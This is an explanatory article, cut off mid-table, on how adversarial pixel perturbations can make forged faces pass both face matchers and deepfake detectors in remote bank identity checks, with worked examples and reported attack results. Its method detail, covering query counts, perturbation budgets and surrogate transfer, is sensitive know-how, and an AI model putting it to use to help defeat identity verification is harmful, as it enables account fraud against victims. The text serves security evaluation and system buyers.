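# Faces altered to pass both face matching and forgery detection

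## How a remote identity check decides whether to accept a face

In remote identity verification, a bank, government office or other service confirms over the internet that people are who they claim to be. Applicants usually photograph an identity document and take a selfie, and a model compares the two faces. Banks call this electronic know-your-customer, or eKYC. Free tools can now put another person's face on a live video, so many services use a second model to estimate whether the selfie is genuine. A fraudster with a forged face then has to get one image past both models, and researchers have studied whether small, calculated changes to the pixels make that possible.

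Ana, an applicant opening an account on her phone, chooses a document type and photographs the document. If it has a contactless chip, the phone can read that too. The issuing state has digitally signed the facial image and data on the chip, so the service can check that nobody has replaced the portrait. Ana then opens the selfie camera, lines up her face on the screen, and waits for the capture and then for a server's decision. In *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks*, Rantahalvari, Silvén and colleagues (2026) recorded 30 people going through the selfie steps in a commercial app.

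The server now has a portrait and a selfie, or a short run of selfie frames. Before any model judges the face, a preparation step cuts it out of the picture. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) describes the standard version, in which software finds the face, marks five landmarks on it, rotates, scales and shifts the picture until the landmarks sit at fixed positions, and then crops it. The face matcher gets only that crop, often just 112 by 112 pixels, and not the photograph that Ana took. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) cites a test in which alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, an early neural face matcher, from 98.87% to 99.63%, removing about two thirds of the errors.

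From here the face goes to several models, each with a narrow job.

| Component | What it receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Face matcher | The document portrait and a selfie frame, both cropped | A similarity score, which a threshold turns into "match" or "no match" |
| Anti-spoofing model | Selfie frames | A score for physical fakes, such as prints, screens and masks |
| Forgery detector | One selfie frame or a run of them | A real-or-fake score |
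| Decision logic | The results of all three | Accept, reject, or ask for a further check |

### What the face matcher computes

A face matcher is a neural network that turns each cropped face into an embedding, a list of typically a few hundred numbers. Engineers train the network to produce similar lists for photographs of the same person and dissimilar lists for photographs of different people. No single number corresponds to a facial feature such as nose width, and a list is meaningful only when compared with another.

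The system usually compares two embeddings by cosine similarity. It scales both lists to length 1, multiplies them entry by entry, and adds up the products. The result lies between −1 and 1, and a higher value means more similar faces. If embeddings had only three numbers, Ana's portrait might give (0.8, 0.6, 0) and her selfie (0.6, 0, 0.8). Their similarity would be 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.48. If a stranger tried to use Ana's passport and their selfie gave (0.28, 0, −0.96), its similarity to her portrait would be 0.8 × 0.28 = 0.224.

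Whether 0.224 counts as a match depends on the threshold, the score at which the service starts to accept. *How Private is Private?* (2026), a comparison of methods for hiding identity in photographs, reports thresholds fitted on three million pairs of different people, using the combined score of several matchers. A threshold of 0.172 let through 1 in 100 pairs of strangers, 0.247 let through 1 in 1,000, and 0.316 let through 1 in 10,000. Ana's 0.48 is above all three. The stranger's 0.224 is above only the lowest, where it produces a false match, meaning that the matcher accepts two different people as one. If Ana takes her selfie in a dark kitchen and scores 0.29, a service with a threshold of 0.247 accepts her, but one with a threshold of 0.316 makes a false non-match, rejecting a genuine pair. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches.

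*Contamination at the Operating Point* (Dai, Taha and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers choose the threshold. They score a large set of impostor pairs (pairs of different people), sort the scores, and set the threshold so that only the permitted share of pairs scores at or above it. With three million pairs and a permitted rate of 1 in 10,000, the threshold is about the 300th-highest score. The threshold applied to everyone therefore depends on a small number of unusually similar pairs, and anything that distorts this group distorts the reported accuracy.

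Dai and colleagues found that many people in a standard test set also appear in the data on which developers train matchers, which distorts the results. A matcher separates faces from its own training data unusually well, so lookalikes get lower scores, the threshold comes out too low, and the matcher appears to reject fewer genuine users than it would among new faces. When the researchers removed the overlapping people and tested the same matcher again, its false non-match rate rose 3.6 times at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, and 13.9 times at 1 in a million. Buyers therefore have reason to ask whether a vendor's accuracy test included people from the training data.

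A threshold is also specific to one matcher and one way of cropping. Since 2021, researchers have copied the same four threshold values from paper to paper, on the understanding that each lets through 1% of strangers. Parlayıcı and colleagues show that the values did roughly that on aligned crops, but let through between 2.3% and 5.4% of strangers on whole photographs, which many of those papers fed to the matcher.

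One standard for real services is NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the identity-proofing rules of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which require a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better and a false non-match rate of 1 in 100 or better. The best matchers meet both limits, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on whether age-estimation models process biometric data. They reject fewer than 1 in 100 genuine pairs at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000.

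All of these figures are for strangers who show their own faces. A better matcher doesn't stop a forger who shows Ana's face, because the forgery is made to produce an embedding close to hers.

### What the forgery detector computes

A forgery detector takes in much the same picture but checks whether the face is fake rather than whose it is. *Deep Learning Technology for Face Forgery Detection* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes the common design, which crops and aligns the face, runs it through a neural network that extracts signs of manipulation, and passes those signs to a classifier that labels the face real or fake. In practice the classifier produces a score, say from 0 for real to 1 for fake, and the operator again picks a threshold. This basic design doesn't use a reference photograph such as Ana's passport portrait, so it can score a face that nobody has ever enrolled.

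Many forgery tools generate only the face region and paste it into an existing frame, which leaves a seam where colour and texture don't quite match. One well-known detector, Face X-ray, computes a greyscale map of that seam and uses it to judge whether the image is forged.

Other detectors use a mathematical transform to separate an image into low frequencies, which carry gradual changes such as the shading across a cheek, and high frequencies, which carry fine detail such as pores and hair. Forged images tend to differ from photographs in the high frequencies, partly because generators enlarge small internal images, which leaves a regular pattern. The detector learns which frequency patterns are typical of forgeries.

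Video adds a third source of evidence, because a forgery may look convincing in each frame but change inconsistently between frames. Amada, Kakizaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images*, build a face matcher into the forgery detector to use this evidence. They compute an embedding for each of 64 frames, then take the difference between consecutive embeddings and between each frame and the registered photograph, which a bank already has on file. Another network classifies the clip from the sequence of differences.

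All such traces are specific to particular tools. A generator that draws the entire image, for example, leaves no seam. Ma and colleagues report that methods based on locating the seam may fail on unfamiliar forgeries, and that detectors easily overfit to the frequency patterns in their training data, meaning that they learn the quirks of those examples instead of something general about forgery. Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) ran a small live test of this problem in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*. Six volunteers took part in 108 video sessions, some as themselves and some wearing another person's face using two real-time tools, DeepFaceLive and FaceFusion. The forgery detector's training data included neither tool. While the volunteers held still, the detector reached an AUC of 0.878. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher fake score than a randomly chosen genuine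 session, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At 0.878, the detector ranks about one such pair in eight the wrong way round. Six people is a very small sample, and the uncertainty interval runs from 0.819 to 0.963, though even the top of that range would be poor for a face matcher.

NIST requires services to analyse submitted media for signs of manipulation and to document how often their software misses the forgeries they test it on. It sets no maximum for that miss rate, although it sets two fixed numerical limits for face matching.

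### Forgery, spoofing and injection

People use "deepfake attack" to mean several things, and the type of attack determines which component could stop it. Digital forgery uses software to generate or alter the face in an image. In physical spoofing, the attacker presents an object to a real camera, such as a printed photograph, a phone screen or a silicone mask. Injection is a delivery method in which the attacker feeds prepared images or video into the system in place of the camera signal.

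Forgery, spoofing and injection can be combined. A forged video played on a tablet held up to Ana's banking app is both a forgery and a spoof. A stolen but genuine recording of Ana, fed in through a virtual camera (a program that poses as a camera), is an injection without forgery. For an altered face, the most important combination is forgery plus injection, because the attacker controls the pixels that enter the pipeline and no lens, paper or screen blurs a delicate alteration.

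An anti-spoofing model is weak against that combination because its developers built it to find glare, paper edges and screen texture, and an injected video has none of these. NIST says that anti-spoofing and live document capture make such an attack harder, since the forgery has to get past them as well, but that they cannot cover every case. It also says that comparing the face with the document does not prevent these attacks. Firc and colleagues point out that the main international standard for testing anti-spoofing, ISO/IEC 30107-3, does not cover virtual-camera injection. NIST's latest revision adds requirements on injection, and the Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, published the corresponding criteria for assessors in March 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

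Forgeries come in two main types. In face swapping, the attacker sits before the camera, and software replaces the attacker's face with Ana's while keeping the attacker's movements. In reenactment, software changes the expression and movement in a picture of Ana, making her blink, turn or smile on command. Both give the face matcher something that looks like Ana, but they give the forgery detector different evidence. A swap usually has a seam around the face, while reenactment leaves the identity consistent. Amada and colleagues note that detectors built on identity embeddings have done well on swaps but poorly on reenactment, which is why the team turned to changes over time.

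### Small changes computed to alter a decision

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to alter a model's decision. It changes each pixel value slightly in the direction that moves the model's output the way the attacker wants. An image has tens of thousands of pixel values, so the small effects add up. Random noise of the same size rarely helps an attacker, and it tends to hurt an attack on a forgery detector. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) observed in *Exploring Decision-based Black-box Attacks on Face Forgery Detection* that detectors usually label faces with random noise as fake, since noise is a form of manipulation.

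Researchers limit the size of the change with a perturbation budget, written ε. If x is the original image and δ the perturbation, the rule is that no entry of δ may exceed ε in either direction:

max |δᵢ| ≤ ε

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.05 lets each value change by up to about 13 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. This limit applies to each pixel separately. It doesn't directly measure whether a person would notice the changes, though smaller limits generally make them harder to see.

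Kilany and Mahfouz distinguish obfuscation, where the attacker wants to avoid a match, from impersonation, where the attacker wants to match somebody else. Much published work concerns obfuscation, often as a privacy tool for people who post photos online. Bank fraud needs impersonation, so results from the privacy literature don't automatically apply to it.

The preparation step resizes and crops any perturbation along with the face, so the model doesn't receive it as the attacker saved it. Parlayıcı and colleagues tested the effect of realistic alignment and cropping on photographs with perturbations meant to prevent matching. Earlier researchers would have fed these photographs to the matcher whole. The success rate of a standard attack fell from 54.8% to 24.3%, while that of the team's own attack fell only from 92.9% to 86.0%. The pipeline can therefore remove much of a perturbation,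 but it isn't a reliable defence. The team recovered most of the loss by including the alignment step when calculating the perturbation.

How well an attacker can compute a perturbation depends on how much they know about the system. NIST (2025), in a separate report on attacks against machine learning, calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's design and training data. The attacker can then calculate exactly how each pixel affects the output. Few real attackers know this much, and testers use white-box attacks mainly to measure the worst case. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its learned parameters.

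In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no inside information and learns from the system's replies, so the content of those replies matters a great deal. If the service returns a confidence score, the attacker can see how each change to the image affects the score and estimate which changes will help. If it returns only accept or reject, most changes don't alter the reply, and the attacker has to search along the boundary between accepted and rejected images. NIST reports that even then, recent techniques need relatively few queries, typically under 1,000. That is a small number for an online service that sells image analysis by the call, but a large one for someone opening a bank account, at least where the bank limits failed attempts.

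An attacker who cannot send the target enough queries can work on a surrogate, a model they can inspect and use in place of the unknown target. They compute the perturbation on the surrogate and hope it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. Perturbations often transfer to some degree, and NIST cites evidence that separately trained models learn overlapping decision boundaries. But transfer is never guaranteed, and to pass a remote identity check the perturbation must transfer to both a matcher and a forgery detector that the attacker may know nothing about.

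### Why one image has to satisfy two models

The decision logic usually demands that every check pass. Amada and colleagues write the rule down for an eKYC system with a face matcher and a liveness check, which tests for a live person at the camera: the system accepts the applicant only if the matcher returns "verified" and the liveness check returns "detected". A forgery detector joins the list in the same way. Write s(x, r) for the similarity between selfie x and reference portrait r, and d(x) for the detector's fake score. The service accepts when

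s(x, r) ≥ τ and d(x) < κ

where τ and κ are the two thresholds. A superb match cannot buy back a bad forgery score. Rantahalvari and colleagues apply the same principle to an extra signal, the motion of the phone during the selfie: suspicious motion can count against an applicant, but good motion never overturns a rejection by the face matcher. The price is that each added check turns away some honest applicants, which is one reason to measure the errors of the system as a whole.

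The same x appears in both conditions of the rule, so an attacker can't send a clean picture of Ana to the matcher and a doctored one to the detector. In Firc and colleagues' system, each detector gets its own crop, but all the crops come from the same frames, so any change the attacker makes to a frame appears in all of them.

Suppose a face swap scores 0.45 against Ana's portrait, above the matching threshold of 0.316, but the forgery detector catches it. The attacker adds a perturbation to hide the traces of forgery. The matcher also receives the altered pixels, which shift the embedding. The swap can lose 0.13 of similarity and still match. If it loses more, it no longer matches, even though it now fools the forgery detector.

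## Working out what an altered face must do to pass both checks

That swap already matches Ana, so the attacker only has to get past the forgery detector. The perturbation has a different task when the attacker starts from a different image. An attacker who starts from their own face doesn't match Ana and must create a match. A customer whom the bank has barred, and who reapplies under a new name, still matches the old record and must remove that match.

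| Starting image | Matches the enrolled face? | Passes as genuine? | What the perturbation must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face swap that shows the victim | Usually | No | Change the detector's verdict and keep the match |
| Reenactment of the victim's own photo | Yes | No | Change the detector's verdict and keep the match, across a whole clip |
| Attacker's own face, or a spoof that shows it | No | Own face yes, spoof no | Gain a match and look genuine |
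| Face of a person who wants to avoid a match | Yes | Yes | Lose the match and keep looking genuine |

The two middle columns describe the image before the attacker adds anything, and they assume that the detector works.

### Where the match comes from

In a face swap, the resemblance that passes the matcher comes from the swap itself, not the perturbation. *NullSwap* (2025), a paper on protecting photographs against swapping, describes the usual pipeline, in which a generator extracts identity features from a photograph of the victim, fuses them into another person's face and reconstructs the image. A matcher that accepts the result has correctly measured its resemblance to the victim, even though the image is forged.

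In *DeepFakes* (Korshunov and Marcel, 2018), two neural matchers accepted 85.62% and 95.00% of the high-quality swapped videos, without any adversarial perturbation. Generators have improved since. On two sets of face photographs, a matcher linked swaps made with *DiffSwap++* (2025) to the victim's identity more often than it did swaps from rival generators. Poor image quality does not reliably protect the victim. *FaceSwapGuard* (2025) criticizes earlier protective methods for degrading a swap's appearance while leaving the victim's identity intact.

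Hardening the matcher against adversarial perturbations therefore does not help against this attack, because the perturbation only has to change the detector's decision. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, lists forgeries designed to evade financial institutions' detectors as a separate category.

The forger may face a trade-off before adding any perturbation, though. *DiffSwap++* reports that generators which keep less of the victim's identity often do better on pose and expression, because they avoid the changes to facial structure that identity requires. A tester can measure how well a generator keeps identity by running its raw output through a face matcher. *Face Deepfakes* (2025) describes such a test with 36 people and five matchers. It compares forged videos of a person with a genuine video that was not used to make them, and calculates the share whose similarity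 exceeds a threshold set from the matcher's false acceptance rate. The margin above the threshold is how much a later perturbation can lower a video's score before it fails the match.

A reenactment should pass face matching by a wide margin, since software animates the victim's own picture. Amada and colleagues assume that the attacker has only the photo on the victim's document and that the matcher returns "verified". Forgery detection is harder to pass because their detector tracks the embedding from frame to frame. A perturbation that shifts the embedding a little differently in each frame could leave every frame matching the victim but still let the detector identify the clip as fake.

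An attacker who starts from their own face has the opposite problem. The face is real, so there is no forgery to detect, but the attacker must bring its embedding close to the target's. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Both Face Recognition and Face Anti-spoofing Models*, studied a harder case, in which the attacker's image is also a spoof and so starts out failing both checks. They point out that pasting an adversarial pattern onto a face often makes the anti-spoofing model reject the image as a spoof before it reaches the matcher.

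Obfuscation means avoiding a match. *Phantom* (2026), a paper on protecting faces from swapping, calls it dodging. It is pointless in an ordinary selfie check, which rejects a person who doesn't match their own passport. It is useful against a service that searches its existing records, for instance to stop one person from collecting several identity documents under different names, a use that Kilany and Mahfouz list. Dodging is generally easier than impersonation, since almost any other embedding will do. According to Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, forcing an image classifier to give a chosen wrong answer is about an order of magnitude harder than forcing it to give any wrong answer.

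### Joint evasion as a set of conditions

All four rows of the table fit one definition. Let x be the starting image, δ the perturbation and r the enrolled portrait. As before, d is the fake score with threshold κ, and s is the similarity with threshold τ. An impersonator achieves joint evasion by finding a δ that meets three conditions at once:

max |δᵢ| ≤ ε

d(x + δ) < κ

s(x + δ, r) ≥ τ

For a dodger, the last condition is reversed to s(x + δ, r) < τ. If the service also runs an anti-spoofing model, its score adds another threshold condition.

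Much published work solves only part of this problem. Chen and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation that makes the detector classify a forged face as real, but their objective did not include identity. When they checked face matching afterwards, the share of forged faces that still matched had fallen only slightly, from 73.75% to 73.39%. However, the matcher had already rejected about a quarter of the forgeries before the perturbation because the resemblance was too weak.

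Each possible perturbation can be treated as a point. For an image with two pixels, the points fill a plane. For a real image, they fill a space with tens of thousands of dimensions, but the same reasoning applies. The points that pass the detector form its feasible region, and the points that pass the matcher form another. The budget limits the attacker to a box around zero, the point where nothing is changed. Joint evasion is possible when the two regions overlap inside the box. If both regions reach into the box but don't overlap there, the attacker can beat either model separately but can't beat both with the same image.

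Zhou and colleagues score their attacks by counting only the images that pass both the matcher and the anti-spoofing model.

The regions also show how much a second check adds to the budget an attacker needs. Passing the detector alone and passing the matcher alone each require some minimum budget. The minimum for passing both is at least as large as either, because any image that passes both models also passes each. The second check adds the difference between this joint minimum and the larger of the two single-model minimums. A swap that already matches needs no budget to pass the matcher alone, so the difference is the extra budget beyond what the detector requires.

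### An example with two pixels

Suppose an image has two pixels that matter, and the attacker changes them by a and b. The starting image is a swap that matches but looks forged. Both scores here are measured from their thresholds, and a score of exactly 0 passes:

forgery score = 0.30 + 2a + b (passes at 0 or below)

match margin = 0.10 + 3a − b (passes at 0 or above)

With no change, the forgery score is 0.30, which fails, and the match margin is 0.10, which passes.

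An attacker who cares only about the detector lowers both pixels as far as the budget allows. With a = b = −ε, the forgery score is 0.30 − 3ε, which reaches 0 at ε = 0.10. The detector then accepts the face as genuine, but the match margin is 0.10 − 0.30 + 0.10 = −0.10, so the face no longer matches Ana.

The trouble is the pixel a. Lowering it helps with the detector but hurts the match even more. Lowering b helps with both. So the attacker should ease off on a and push harder on b, which takes a bigger budget because the budget limits each pixel separately. At a = −0.08 and b = −0.14:

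forgery score = 0.30 − 0.16 − 0.14 = 0

match margin = 0.10 − 0.24 + 0.14 = 0

The altered face passes both checks with ε = 0.14, and no smaller ε works. Passing the detector requires 2a + b ≤ −0.30, and keeping the match requires 3a − b ≥ −0.10. Multiplying the first inequality by 3 and subtracting twice the second eliminates a and leaves 5b ≤ −0.70, so b must be −0.14 or lower whatever the value of a. Adding the second check therefore raises the smallest workable ε from 0.10 to 0.14.

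If we change one sign so that the match margin is 0.10 − 3a − b, lowering either pixel helps with both models. The detector-only attack at a = b = −0.10 then gives a match margin of 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.50, up from 0.10. Passing both checks therefore requires no larger change to the pixels than passing the detector alone.

Other versions of the match margin, with the forgery score left as it was, fill in the rest of the picture.

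| Match margin | Smallest ε that passes both | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 + 3a − b | 0.14 | Nothing: the example above |
| 0.20 + 3a − b | 0.10 | The swap resembles the victim more closely |
| 0 + 3a − b | 0.18 | The swap only just matches |
| −0.20 + 3a − b | 0.26 | The image doesn't match yet |
| 0.10 − 3a − b | 0.10 | The same pixel changes help with both models |
| 0.10 + 2a + b | None | Every gain on one model is an equal loss on the other |

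With 0.20 of slack, changing pixel a to help with one model still hurts with the other. But the face can lose some match score and still pass, so the second check doesn't require a larger perturbation. A better forgery therefore needs a smaller perturbation. If the service raised the match threshold by 0.10, the original example would become the row that starts from 0, but the service would also reject more honest customers.

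In the row that starts from −0.20, the attacker has to both gain a match and look genuine. This attacker would need a perturbation of 0.05 to pass the matcher alone and 0.10 to pass the detector alone, but 0.26 to pass both, which is well over the sum. So if small perturbations beat each model when tested separately, we still know little about how hard it is to beat the pair.

In the last row, the attacker needs 2a + b to be at most −0.30 to pass the detector and at least −0.10 to pass the matcher. These regions don't overlap, so the attacker can't pass both checks with any budget.

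### When the gradients agree and when they conflict

The numbers in front of a and b form the gradient, which is the list of rates at which a model's score changes as each pixel changes. In the example, the forgery score has the gradient (2, 1), and the original match margin has (3, −1). Real models have curved scores, so their gradients differ from image to image, but the gradient still gives a good estimate of how a small change to an image affects the score.

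Whether two gradients conflict depends on which direction helps the attacker with each model. The forgery score should fall, so its direction is (−2, −1). The match margin should stay high, so its direction is (3, −1). Multiplying these entry by entry and adding gives −6 + 1 = −5. The result is negative, so the gradients conflict, and a step straight towards passing one check is a step away from passing the other. With the changed sign, the match direction is (−3, −1) and the result is 6 + 1 = 7, so the gradients are aligned. Dividing each result by the product of the two directions' lengths gives cosines of −0.71 and 0.99, on the same −1 to 1 scale that matchers use for embeddings.

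The attack can still work when the two checks conflict. At a cosine of −0.71, the attacker in the example passed both with a change of 0.14. The attack fails only in the last row of the table, where the cosine is exactly −1, and even there a swap with 0.30 of slack would pass. With tens of thousands of pixels, the changes that help against two different models are very unlikely to be exactly opposite at every pixel, so some direction will usually improve the result on one model without worsening it much on the other.

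Conflict between the two checks makes a successful attack harder to find. Zhou and colleagues attribute the conflict to the difference between the two tasks, and found that reducing it improved their results on both models together. Bryniarski and colleagues, who attacked image classifiers guarded by detectors, observed that the gradients for fooling the classifier and evading the detector often point in nearly opposite directions. When they do, a search that improves one score and then the other keeps reversing its earlier gains.

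They also describe a more mundane failure, perturbation waste, in which the search overshoots on one condition while still failing the other. In the two-pixel example, a search that lowers both pixels by the full 0.14 gets a forgery score of −0.12, much better than it needs, but a match margin of −0.18, so it fails face matching. Someone who tried only this search would wrongly report that a budget of 0.14 isn't enough.

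Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, put the effect of agreement between gradients into a formula. They studied networks that perform several tasks on one image, such as labelling objects and estimating depth, under an attacker who wants to spoil all of them. For two tasks, the joint vulnerability relative to a single task comes to

√((1 + ρ) / 2)

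where ρ measures how far the two gradients vary together, from −1 to 1. At ρ = 1 the tasks are effectively the same, and the second adds nothing. At ρ = 0 the result is 0.71, so the attacker needs roughly 1.4 times the change for the same effect. At ρ = −0.5 it is 0.5, and the attacker needs about double.

The formula predicts the direction of the effect better than its size. It assumes tiny changes and gradients that are similar in size and average out to zero. It measures the average damage across tasks, whereas a bank requires the face to pass every check. It also leaves out slack, which alone moved the result between 0.10 and 0.26 in the two-pixel example.

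A second check can add little difficulty even when it looks like an obstacle. Singh, Kakizaki and Araki (2023), in *Simultaneous Adversarial Attacks On Multiple Face Recognition System Components*, combined a matcher with the component that finds the face in the picture. A large patch shaped like an eyeglass frame gives an impersonator more pixels to alter, but it also hides the face. On photographs of five people, a plain patch lowered the software's average probability of detecting a face from 0.78–0.93 to 0.47–0.55. When the team computed the patch's pattern for both conditions together, the probability rose to 0.85–0.95, higher than for the uncovered face in every case, and the patch still impersonated the target. Testing only the plain patch would have greatly overstated the protection offered by the second component, though the study covered only five people and the team had full access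 to both models.

### What a second check has cost attackers on image classifiers

Deceiving both a face matcher and a forgery detector is a special case of an older problem. Researchers who failed to make image classifiers resist adversarial perturbations tried adding a detector to reject perturbed images, so an attacker had to deceive both. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten such defences from seven papers on small images of handwritten digits and small colour photographs of objects. They attacked each defence with full knowledge of how it worked, and all ten failed. They also measured how much an image had to change to defeat each defence, using the overall distance between the original and altered images, which is a different measure from ε.

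| Defence | Images | Change needed, compared with no defence |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the image before classifying it | Digits | The same |
| Teach the classifier an extra class, "adversarial" | Digits | 1.1 times |
| Add a second network that reads the classifier's inner layers | Photographs | 1.34 times |
| Check whether the classifier's inner values look typical for the class | Digits | 1.86 times |
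| Switch off random parts of the classifier and see whether its answer holds | Photographs | About 5 times |

Blurring did not increase the size of the perturbation needed, because it is a fixed calculation. The attacker treats it as one more layer of the classifier and computes the perturbation through it. The check on inner values nearly doubled the size of the perturbation needed on digits. On photographs, it failed even against an attacker who ignored it, since the altered images usually scored as more typical than the originals.

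Randomness increased the required change the most, because an attacker who can't know which parts of the network will be off has to find a change that works for nearly every version. That change must lie where many feasible regions overlap, instead of just two. Even so, the altered photographs looked unchanged to the eye. A fivefold increase means little if the original change was minute, and the same is true of the factor of 1.4 in Mao and colleagues' formula. For a buyer, the size of change at which an attack becomes possible is more useful than the percentage by which a second check raises it.

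These defences had looked good at first because they were tested against oblivious attackers. *PAD* (2023), a paper on detecting malicious software, separates these attackers, who compute their changes without considering the second model, from adaptive ones, who also try to fool it. Carlini and Wagner found that the extra "adversarial" class caught 98.5% of the images that an oblivious attacker made from digits. An adaptive attacker succeeded every time by changing the images 10% more.

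An adaptive attack can also fail because its search was poor, so a failed attack doesn't prove that no image can pass both checks. In Carlini and Wagner's first attempt on the randomised classifier, 60% of the images were still detected. After they rewrote the objective to make it easier to search, 98% evaded detection. Bryniarski and colleagues later attacked a defence whose designers had reported a 2% success rate for attacks. Using a search that avoided wasted or conflicting steps, they reached 100% within the same limit on the perturbation.

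These results may not fully carry over to faces. The detectors in these studies look for the perturbation itself, so a clean image passes and the attacker's change sets them off. A forgery detector looks for traces of forgery, which are present before the perturbation is added, so the perturbation has to hide them. The parallel is close for someone who alters their own genuine face. A face swap is the reverse case, because it already passes face matching but still has to pass forgery detection.

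The other difference is how much the attacker knows about the models, which seems to matter more than the second check does. With full knowledge, Carlini and Wagner needed an average change of 2.05 on digits without a defence and 2.26 against the extra-class detector. When they had to work from a surrogate trained on different data, the figures were 5.1 and 5.3. Not knowing the model made the change needed about two and a half times as large, while adding the detector in the surrogate case increased it by 4%.

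When gradients conflict, uncertainty about the real models adds more to the budget an attacker needs if the image must pass both checks. At ε = 0.14, the attacker in the two-pixel example has exactly one workable point, which lies on both thresholds. If the real match margin starts at 0.09 instead of the 0.10 that the surrogate suggested, the image fails. A careful attacker would want a cushion of, say, 0.05 on each score. That raises the required budget from 0.10 to about 0.117 against the detector alone, and from 0.14 to 0.19 against both models.

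## What experiments on both checks have found

The two-pixel example uses invented numbers. Measuring how much slack a forgery really has, and how badly a change aimed at one model disturbs the other, requires tests on trained models. Three research groups have altered a face image and reported the effect on two components of a verification system. Only Chen and colleagues included a forgery detector, and most of their forgeries already matched the victim. Zhou and colleagues paired the matcher with an anti-spoofing model and used spoofs that did not match anyone useful to an attacker. Singh and colleagues paired the matcher with the software that finds the face in the picture.

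### Forgeries that already match

The 2023 study by Chen and colleagues used forged frames from FaceForensics++ and CelebDF, two public video collections from 2019 and 2020, and the newest of the six detectors dates from 2022. The results show how detectors of that period behaved, and a product on sale in 2026 may behave differently.

The attacker in this experiment saw only the verdict, real or fake, and could submit up to 10,000 versions of each image. The perturbation budget was ε = 0.05. The team attacked 560 frames from FaceForensics++ with these results:

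| Forgery detector | Evidence it uses | Accuracy before the attack | Forgeries accepted as real after it | Average queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Pixels | 94.9% | 100% | 22 |
| Xception | Pixels | 95.2% | 100% | 13 |
| EfficientNet-b4 | Pixels | 95.6% | 97.0% | 40 |
| ViT-B | Pixels | 93.5% | 100% | 140 |
| F3Net | Frequencies | 97.5% | 100% | 152 |
| M2TR | Frequencies | 97.9% | 100% | 79 |

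On 500 frames from CelebDF, the attack succeeded every time against all six detectors. A detector's accuracy on ordinary forgeries did not predict its resistance to the attack. F3Net and M2TR were the most accurate detectors on FaceForensics++, but the attack still succeeded against them every time. Against F3Net, the attack needed an average of only 13 queries on CelebDF, though F3Net had required the most queries of any detector on FaceForensics++.

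Chen and colleagues ran seven older attack methods on the same frames, and three of them never got a single FaceForensics++ forgery past EfficientNet-b4. Two of those three succeeded on every CelebDF frame against the same type of detector. A tester who had tried only those three methods on FaceForensics++ would have called EfficientNet-b4 secure, even though a better search beat it 97% of the time.

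The main attack lowered the match rate from 73.75% to 73.39%, a loss of two of the 560 frames. Two cruder attacks lost six and ten frames. The images were made to fool the Xception detector, and all three attacks got every frame past it. Every altered frame that matched therefore also passed the detector, so the main attack's joint pass rate was about 73%. Chen and colleagues don't give that figure, but it follows from their tables.

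This result is surprising because the attack did nothing to preserve the match. In terms of the two-pixel example, either the gradients did not conflict much or most forgeries started well above the match threshold. The match rate is consistent with both explanations, so a tester would need the similarity scores from before and after the attack to tell which is right.

The 73% is also an average across two kinds of forgery, since FaceForensics++ contains fakes made with two face-swapping tools and two reenactment tools. If nearly all the reenactments matched, as one would expect, the swaps must have matched much less than 73% of the time. The risk from swaps alone therefore can't be estimated from this average.

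Chen and colleagues also found that a perturbation computed against a face matcher sped up their search against the forgery detector. The average number of queries fell from 58 to 27 for ResNet50, but only from 168 to 160 for ViT-B. They attribute the effect to similarities in what the models' inner layers compute, which matters when a buyer chooses a pair of models. Adding a forgery detector therefore doesn't necessarily give the attacker an unrelated problem to solve.

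Many systems outside the laboratory compress uploaded pictures as JPEG files, which discards fine detail and can erase a perturbation along with it. In a further test, adding JPEG compression to the pipeline raised the average number of queries from 22 to 37, but the success rate stayed at 100%. The attacker could see the verdicts on compressed images, so the search found changes that survived compression.

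In the other test, the attacker could not query the target detector. The team computed perturbations against a detector on CelebDF, then measured how well the attack transferred to the same type of detector on FaceForensics++. ResNet50 classified 59.6% of the altered forgeries as real, compared with 8.8% of unaltered ones. For ViT-B, the figures were 81.0% and 17.8%. The attack transferred substantially, but the attacker already knew the detector's design, which a bank's supplier doesn't publish.

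In all of these tests, the attacker also received the forgery detector's result separately, which a bank would not normally allow. An applicant usually gets one reply for the whole system, so a rejection could come from the matcher, the anti-spoofing model or the forgery detector. Even the easiest cases took about a dozen queries, and a dozen failed applications with nearly the same face ought to attract attention.

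### A larger budget with fewer joint passes

Chen and colleagues then attacked two commercial services from the Chinese company Tencent, a forgery detector and a face matcher. They used 100 frames from FaceForensics++ and allowed up to 1,000 queries per frame. They tested two limits on how far each pixel value could move, about 16 of 255 steps (ε = 0.062) and about 32 (ε = 0.125). For comparison, the table includes SignFlip, the stronger of the two older methods they tried on these services.

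| Attack | Budget ε | Passed the forgery detector | Reported match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' method | 0.062 | 66% | 38% |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 0.125 | 75% | 27% |
| SignFlip | 0.062 | 40% | 21% |
| SignFlip | 0.125 | 74% | 24% |

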